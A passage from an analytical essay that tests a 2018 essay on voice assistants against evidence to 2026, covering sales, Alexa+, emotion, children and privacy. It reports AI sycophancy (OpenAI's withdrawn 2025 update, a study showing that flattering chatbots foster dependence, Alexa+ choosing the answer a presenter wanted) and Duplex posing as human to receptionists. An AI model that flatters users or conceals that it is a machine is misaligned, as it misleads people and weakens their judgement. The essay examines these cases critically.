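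That is a sharper description of the business than Shulevitz gave. Kraemer's explanation of how the selling would work was weaker. He described Facebook's automated auctions, in which advertisers bid for each user's attention, and imagined Amazon feeding voices into a similar system, but gave no evidence that it was doing so. He also called Alexa an agent "listening in 24 hours a day", which overlooks the wake word.

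### Confession and prayer

Vance Morgan, who teaches philosophy and writes about religious faith, read the essay in religious terms, which its other readers did not. In January 2019 he wrote for the Collegeville Institute, a Christian study centre in Minnesota, that he had found it fascinating but was not gripped until he reached Shulevitz's prediction that assistants would be omniscient, omnipresent and able to draw out confessions. Believers use those words about God. To him, opening oneself to an unseen listener, who may not be real in any familiar sense, sounded a lot like prayer.

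The comparison fails because Alexa usually replies, while God, in Morgan's experience, is "frustratingly silent", and people would throw out an assistant that never replied. He therefore suggested that the value of prayer may begin with its effect on the person praying, who might discover needs and hopes that ordinary conversation does not bring out. He thought talking to an assistant could be similarly therapeutic, but that Alexa could not deal with the questions about life, death and meaning that the deepest prayer raises.

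Morgan's comparison suggests another explanation for Shulevitz's "I'm lonely" exchange, though he did not intend it as an objection to her. Perhaps the relief came from saying the words aloud, and the voice that answered mattered less than she supposed. But the comparison leaves out the commercial half of her argument.

Readers' comments under the essay are among the few public reactions from people who were not professional critics. One commenter recalled a talk by a British Army chaplain, Andrew Totten, who said that anyone can ask Alexa for the Church of England and then for a prayer. The commenter found this alien but thought it might give soldiers who had grown up without religion a way to approach it. Morgan replied that his wife had asked Siri to pray with her, and Siri had answered that it did not understand.

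When he wrote the first version, Morgan had no voice assistant and suspected that he would treat one as his new best friend. By the time Patheos published *Praying with Alexa*, a later version of the essay, he had lived with Alexa for about eighteen months. "I yell at Alexa a lot," he wrote, because it seemed hard of hearing, though he joked that they had developed a solid relationship. This is only one household, and yelling at a device doesn't rule out attachment to it, but his experience resembles that of Shulevitz's sister-in-law more than Shulevitz's own. He still left the argument about confession almost unchanged in the later version.

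None of these writers asked whether a voice makes people confess more. Morgan repeated as fact the disputed finding that people read feelings better when they can't see the speaker's face.

### Critics who placed the danger elsewhere

Other writers on voice assistants, though not replying to Shulevitz, help show what was distinctive about her argument. A year before her essay, Wadhwa and Salkever (2017), in *Alexa! Give Us Back Our Freedom!*, made a case against voice assistants that does not depend on users forming an emotional bond with them. They argue that people can't remember ten spoken results, so an assistant reads out two or three, and the best pizza place in town may be left out if it has not paid for a position. When a customer asks for olive oil, Amazon chooses the bottle, and they cite the research firm L2's finding that Amazon was more likely to choose its own brands.

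Shulevitz thought trust mattered partly because Alexa gives a single spoken answer. In Wadhwa and Salkever's account, trust is hardly necessary, because someone who dislikes Alexa and shouts at it still gets whichever olive oil Amazon selects. Their claim is also easier to check than hers, since a researcher can order the same goods by voice and on a screen and compare what arrives.

Natale and Cooke (2020), in *Browsing with Alexa*, extend the point from shopping to knowledge. A search on Google's website leads to many sources, while the same question put to Google Assistant often produces a single answer from Wikipedia. This is partly because reading out alternatives takes time, and not just because of the company's choices. Users already rarely looked past the first page of search results, so they lose less than the size of the web would suggest, but on a screen they could see that there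 were more.

Natale and Cooke add that when an assistant answers in its own voice, it can hide where the answer came from, so Google appears to know everything even though Wikipedia's volunteers did the work. Shulevitz had also used the word "omniscient", but she meant a perfect memory of what people had told their assistants. She worried about how much a company could learn about its users, while Natale and Cooke worry that users can find out little for themselves. They also raise the question of fairness, which her essay does not. Voice assistants can help people with impaired sight, but they can shut out people with hearing or speech disabilities, and they work less well for speakers of small languages and people using a second language.

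Popular fiction about Alexa was more hostile to it than Shulevitz was. Atalaia and Gunderson (2025), in *Alexa's Monstrous Agency*, compare three of Amazon's Super Bowl advertisements with six popular horror stories from an online forum. They found fears of corporate control and surveillance, unpredictable machines, and the vulnerability of the home. The paper opens with a real fault from early 2018, when Alexa startled its owners by laughing for no apparent reason. Horror stories naturally favour menace over comfort, so they are poor evidence of what most owners felt. Still, Shulevitz differs from the stories in readily admitting that she wanted to believe her own device's glitch, a whispered "Sweet dreams".

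The critic whose views are closest to Shulevitz's is Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT whose 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, is about the chatbots that came later. Cooperman (2026), in an essay of the same title, sets out several fears that Shulevitz had raised about children, solitude and friends who never object. Like Greenfield, Turkle values friction, but he meant the pause before a purchase, while she means the tiresome needs of other people, which she thinks make a friendship close.

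Turkle disagrees sharply with Google's designers over honesty. She holds that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". On that view, no assistant that says "I" could obey Emma Coats's rule against pretending to be a person. When the assistant comforted Shulevitz by saying "I wish I had arms", it was truthful about having no arms, but it also claimed to have a wish. Kraemer took much the same view as Turkle in 2018, when he called Google's efforts to avoid such claims "just legalistic" and predicted that children would hear someone telling them the truth.

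An adult who knows that a machine is talking may take "I" as a convention, without believing anything false. Turkle's example of an eight-year-old boy in Chicago is more troubling. He uses one phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT, and he regards them as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by phone. But it isn't clear that the pronoun is responsible. By Turkle's own account, chatbots also make people feel special by remembering what they said the week before, and soothe them when they are anxious, and a program could do both without saying "I".

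## Which of the predictions held up

Shulevitz cited two forecasts from market analysts about the number of devices. She also made predictions of her own, usually with the word "will". Most of her fears about feelings and children were about what "could" or "might" happen. Those can't be proved wrong by a deadline passing, but later evidence makes some more plausible than others.

| What she wrote | Kind of statement | How it stands in late 2026 |
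|---|---|---|
| 100 million smart speakers by the end of 2018 | Borrowed from Canalys | Right, and slightly low |
| Almost as many voice assistants as people by 2021 | Borrowed from Ovum | Probably too early, and largely about phones |
| The winner of the speaker market will lock in customers and manufacturers | Her forecast | No worldwide winner |
| Assistants will settle into homes first and converse well later | Her forecast | Right about conversation, only partly right about the order |
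| Machines will read feelings, then perform them | Her forecast | Performance came first |
| Assistants might flatter people and befriend children | Her fear | Largely borne out, mostly in text |
| Artificial voices will become indistinguishable from real ones | Her forecast | Close to true for short recordings |
| Smart homes will create new ways to misuse private information | Her forecast | Borne out |

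### Speakers sold and money lost

Canalys (2018) had predicted that the number of installed speakers would "approach" 100 million by the end of the year, which Shulevitz changed to "reach". The next April, Canalys' *Global smart speaker installed base to top 200 million* (2019) put the total for 2018 at 114.0 million. Both figures came from Canalys, but the forecast was clearly about right.

Ovum's forecast is harder to judge. De Renesse (2017), in *Virtual digital assistants to overtake world population by 2021*, expected more than 7.5 billion active devices, only 3.9% of them running Alexa. The count included tablets, wearables, television sets and set-top boxes, as The Next Web explained, and above all smartphones. Shulevitz wrote that "Alexa and her ilk" might outnumber humans in less than half the time mobile phones had taken. But many of the assistants counted came preinstalled on mobile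 phones, so they owed much of their rapid spread to the phones.

Three years later, Juniper Research's *Number of Voice Assistant Devices in Use to Overtake World Population* forecast only 4.2 billion devices by the end of 2020 and predicted that they would outnumber people in 2024. The two firms evidently counted differently, since Juniper's estimate for 2018, reported in PhoneArena's *Today's 2.5 billion voice assistants could grow to 8 billion*, was lower than Ovum's for 2016. Ovum's prediction was probably a few years early, but these figures can't confirm that.

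Smart speakers did become common in American homes. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and about a third said they had one. Parks Associates, a market research firm, found that half of households with internet access had one, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), but it also counted smart displays, which are speakers with a screen. Amazon says customers worldwide have bought more than 600 million devices with Alexa. That total includes any devices their owners have stopped using, as Shulevitz's sister-in-law did when she shut hers in a closet.

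The observers who suspected Amazon of selling its speakers at a loss had good reason. Its devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mobile World Live summarised. Amazon had planned to sell Echos cheaply and earn the money back from what people bought through them. But owners mostly used them to set alarms and ask about the weather. A former employee recalled the worry that "we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer". Fortune (2022) reported in November that the division would take the largest share of about 10,000 layoffs.

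These losses count against Shulevitz's argument that a company would profit from the trust its assistant inspired. Millions of people talked to Alexa for years but bought very little through it.

She also predicted that whichever company cornered the market would lock in appliance makers and customers. No company cornered it worldwide. Canalys' *Smart speaker market booms in 2018, driven by Google, Alibaba and Xiaomi* attributes that year's growth to three of Amazon's rivals, and neither Amazon nor Google had a presence in China. Amazon is much stronger in the United States, where Parks Associates credits it with 78% of recent smart display purchases.

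In 2026, the clearest case of Amazon shutting out a rival involved its shopping site rather than its speakers. That September it blocked Muse, a Meta AI agent that can shop for users, from the site. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts the next month that he expected customers to buy mainly through the company's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 400 million people had used the assistant in a year. But customers can also use it in Amazon's app and on its website without an Echo, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), so the 400 million isn't a count of people who shop by voice. Jassy also said that American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order, though people with large orders may have more reason to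 ask for help.

### Conversation came from elsewhere

Shulevitz expected assistants to become "much more adroit conversationalists" within her readers' lifetimes and, by then, to "have fully insinuated themselves into our lives". The first prediction came true far sooner than she allowed for. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had 100 million users within two months, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*. By February 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users.

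But ChatGPT began as a chatbot that people typed to, and it had no established place in the home. Smart speakers were slow to adopt large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Amazon unveiled Alexa+, which uses them, in February 2025 (Day and Gurman, 2025, *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*), and opened it to all American customers a year later. By March 2026, EMARKETER's *Alexa Trends & Statistics* was describing ChatGPT's voice mode, not Alexa or Siri, as the kind of product that set the standard for fluent speech.

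The order matters because Shulevitz thought people would find it hard to remove a persuasive machine they were already used to. In the Pew survey, however, more adults used ChatGPT (44%) than had a smart speaker. The old Alexa had not become indispensable either. A Consumer Reports reviewer found that it had grown less reliable over the years, and he had started moving his smart home to other systems before Alexa+ arrived. He thought the new version understood him much better.

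For people who already owned an Echo, events happened in the order she predicted. According to Dataconomy, an Amazon executive said that 97% of Alexa devices could run Alexa+ and that very few people who tried it switched back. A software update could turn a device that many families had bought as a kitchen timer into one that could hold a conversation.

Amazon says Alexa+ users have twice as many conversations with it as they had with the old Alexa, make three times as many purchases and ask for five times as many recipes. Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026) adds that they use it over 50% more to control lights and other devices. Amazon gives no starting figures, and a tripling of purchases means less if users made few before. The first users had asked for access, so they were probably keener than most.

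Independent surveys suggest more modest habits. YouGov found that 59% of Americans who used digital assistants checked the weather with them, 51% played music and 40% set timers or alarms, while only 14% shopped. The survey also covered Google Assistant and Siri, and many Alexa owners did not yet have Alexa+, so it does not fully support Gizmodo's conclusion that the AI upgrades of 2025 had barely changed what people did.

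Some evidence suggests that people are using smart speakers for more personal matters. EMARKETER's *Smart speakers’ next growth opportunity is health* (2026) reports that 34% of speaker owners in a 2026 survey said they asked health questions, such as how to treat a condition, up from 26% two years earlier. The introduction to Shulevitz's essay said that Alexa could "very soon" be a teacher, a therapist, a confidant and an informant. Amazon (2026) advertises homework help, which is something like teaching, along with takeaway orders, restaurant bookings and family calendars. Amazon would be unlikely to advertise that customers confide in Alexa, so the list can't show how often they do.

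### Reading feelings and performing them

Shulevitz thought computers would become "virtuosic" at breaking down the emotion in speech before they could reassemble it into a performance of empathy, but they were able to perform empathy first.

At the Japanese launch of Alexa+ on 28 October 2026, Mai Maruyama, who runs Amazon's Echo business in Japan, told the device that she was nervous in front of so many guests. It replied that press events were nerve-racking, told her by name that she would be fine and suggested a deep breath. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese report of the event, describes the exchange. Maruyama had said she was nervous, so Alexa+ did not need to detect it in her voice. A large language model can produce a sympathetic answer from the words alone, without the hand-labelled recordings that Affectiva was collecting in 2018.

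Maruyama then asked Alexa+ whether it preferred okonomiyaki, a savoury pancake, as people make it in Osaka or in Hiroshima. It praised both and chose Hiroshima. This was the answer Maruyama wanted to hear, and she said she was pleased because she came from there. Under Emma Coats's rule at Google, Alexa+ would have praised both without claiming to prefer either. Amazon may have rehearsed the demonstration, so it is better evidence of how the company wants Alexa+ to sound than of how it behaves in people's homes.

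Progress in reading feelings is less clear. Affectiva reached the car industry as part of Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems that bought it in 2021. Detecting that a driver is drowsy is a much narrower task than listening to Taniya Mishra complain about her day. In a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues also cast doubt on the older part of Affectiva's business, reading emotions from faces. They found that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to feelings, because people are often angry without scowling and scowl for other reasons. The review was about faces, but labelling emotions in voices has a similar weakness, which Shulevitz had noticed.

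Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems in workplaces and schools that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover the home, where Shulevitz expected emotionally skilled machines to have the most power.

### Flattery, companions and children

Shulevitz feared that assistants would "flatter us in our ugliest moments". In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. The company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Shulevitz had imagined a different cause, a designer who programs a bot to keep the mood light. Nobody at OpenAI had to choose flattery, because users approved of answers that pleased them and training on that approval made such answers more common.

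*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace than those who talked to a less agreeable one. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and thought its answers were better. Shulevitz had asked how anyone could program a bot to give tough love. The experiment suggests that a company could build such a bot but might lose customers. The conversations were typed, so the effect did not depend on a voice.

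Turning to a chatbot for comfort is still unusual among American adults. One in ten told Pew that they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. People most often said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships. The Yale Review reports that Character.ai, which offers a library of artificial personalities to talk to, has more than 20 million users. OpenAI and Character.ai both face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots contributed to suicides or self-harm.

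Teenagers have taken up companion chatbots much faster. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's media, 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had tried one and about half used them regularly. Shulevitz had worried about devices that would befriend her teenage children's own children. The chatbots instead reached people who were about six to ten when she wrote. But teenagers mostly communicate with them by text on a phone, although some of the products can also talk.

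The best evidence about children and speakers comes from before the AI upgrades. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, gave questionnaires to 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools in fairly well-off areas. Nearly all had a speaker at home. Of the children, 9% said they told the speaker secrets at least sometimes, and 82% said they did not. The eight- and nine-year-olds were more likely to tell it secrets than the older children. Most children trusted it less than a friend, but 62% of the youngest group trusted it at least as much.

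In interviews, one girl said "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not," meaning that Alexa would not pass a secret on. A boy of about ten said he talked to Alexa after a really bad day because "I don't want to talk to a human". His reason is very close to Shulevitz's own for confiding in her Assistant, and it supports her remark on CBS News that children did the same.

Other children had thought of the commercial objection themselves. A group of the oldest pupils saw no point in telling Alexa their troubles. One said that parents would probably do something about it, but Alexa would "just give you adverts for like, anti-crying material". These pupils could tell a canned reply from a useful one, despite Shulevitz's fear of a "mass-produced interiority". Researchers would need to follow children for years to find out whether better companions weaken that judgement.

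### Voices that pass for human

When Shulevitz wrote that the line between artificial and real voices was "well on its way to disappearing", she had just heard Google's Duplex fool two receptionists. Nadine Lavan and colleagues tested how far this had gone in a 2025 study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They played people short recordings of real speakers and of clones, which software makes by copying a particular person's voice. Listeners judged the clones to be human about as often as they did the real speakers. Artificial voices that did not copy anyone fooled them less often. Listeners could not question the voices, so a clone that passes this test might still fail in a long telephone call.

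Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, but Shulevitz warned that other companies "may not be as honorable". Lawmakers have since made parts of that promise compulsory. A California law in force since July 2019 forbids people to use a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot, but it covers online accounts, not telephone calls. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls, which generally requires the consent of the person called. The EU's AI Act goes further by obliging companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The original start date for this obligation was August 2026.

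Such disclosure rules suit a company like Google, which has a reputation to protect. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money is already committing fraud and won't tell her the voice is artificial.

### What happened to the recordings

Shulevitz predicted that assistants and smart homes would "open up new frontiers for mischief making", and mentioned governments, hackers and companies that sell data. Since then, the main disputes over Alexa have been about what Amazon itself did with customers' recordings. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to and transcribe some of the recordings to improve the software. Shulevitz had described Affectiva's labellers but did not mention that people at Amazon might hear an Echo owner's requests.

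She also wrote that Amazon made it "easy enough" to delete recordings. In May 2023, the company agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and had failed to honour some parents' deletion requests. If the charges were right, her claim was too generous to Amazon, though the company denied breaking the law.

Amazon then removed one of the protections as it moved to more capable AI. On 28 March 2025, it withdrew a setting that had let owners of a few Echo models keep their recordings on the device and send the company only a transcript. Amazon said it was concentrating on AI features that relied on its servers. It also invites customers to give Alexa+ much more to remember than the old Alexa had, including emails, documents and photographs, so that it can tell them, for example, when the dog was last vaccinated. Shulevitz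 had warned of assistants with "perfect cloud-based memories", and in 2026 Amazon was promoting Alexa+ partly on its good memory.

About seven in ten Americans told Pew they expected AI to make their personal information less secure. But when YouGov asked people why they did not use a digital assistant, only 19% mentioned privacy, while 42% said they did not see the need for one.
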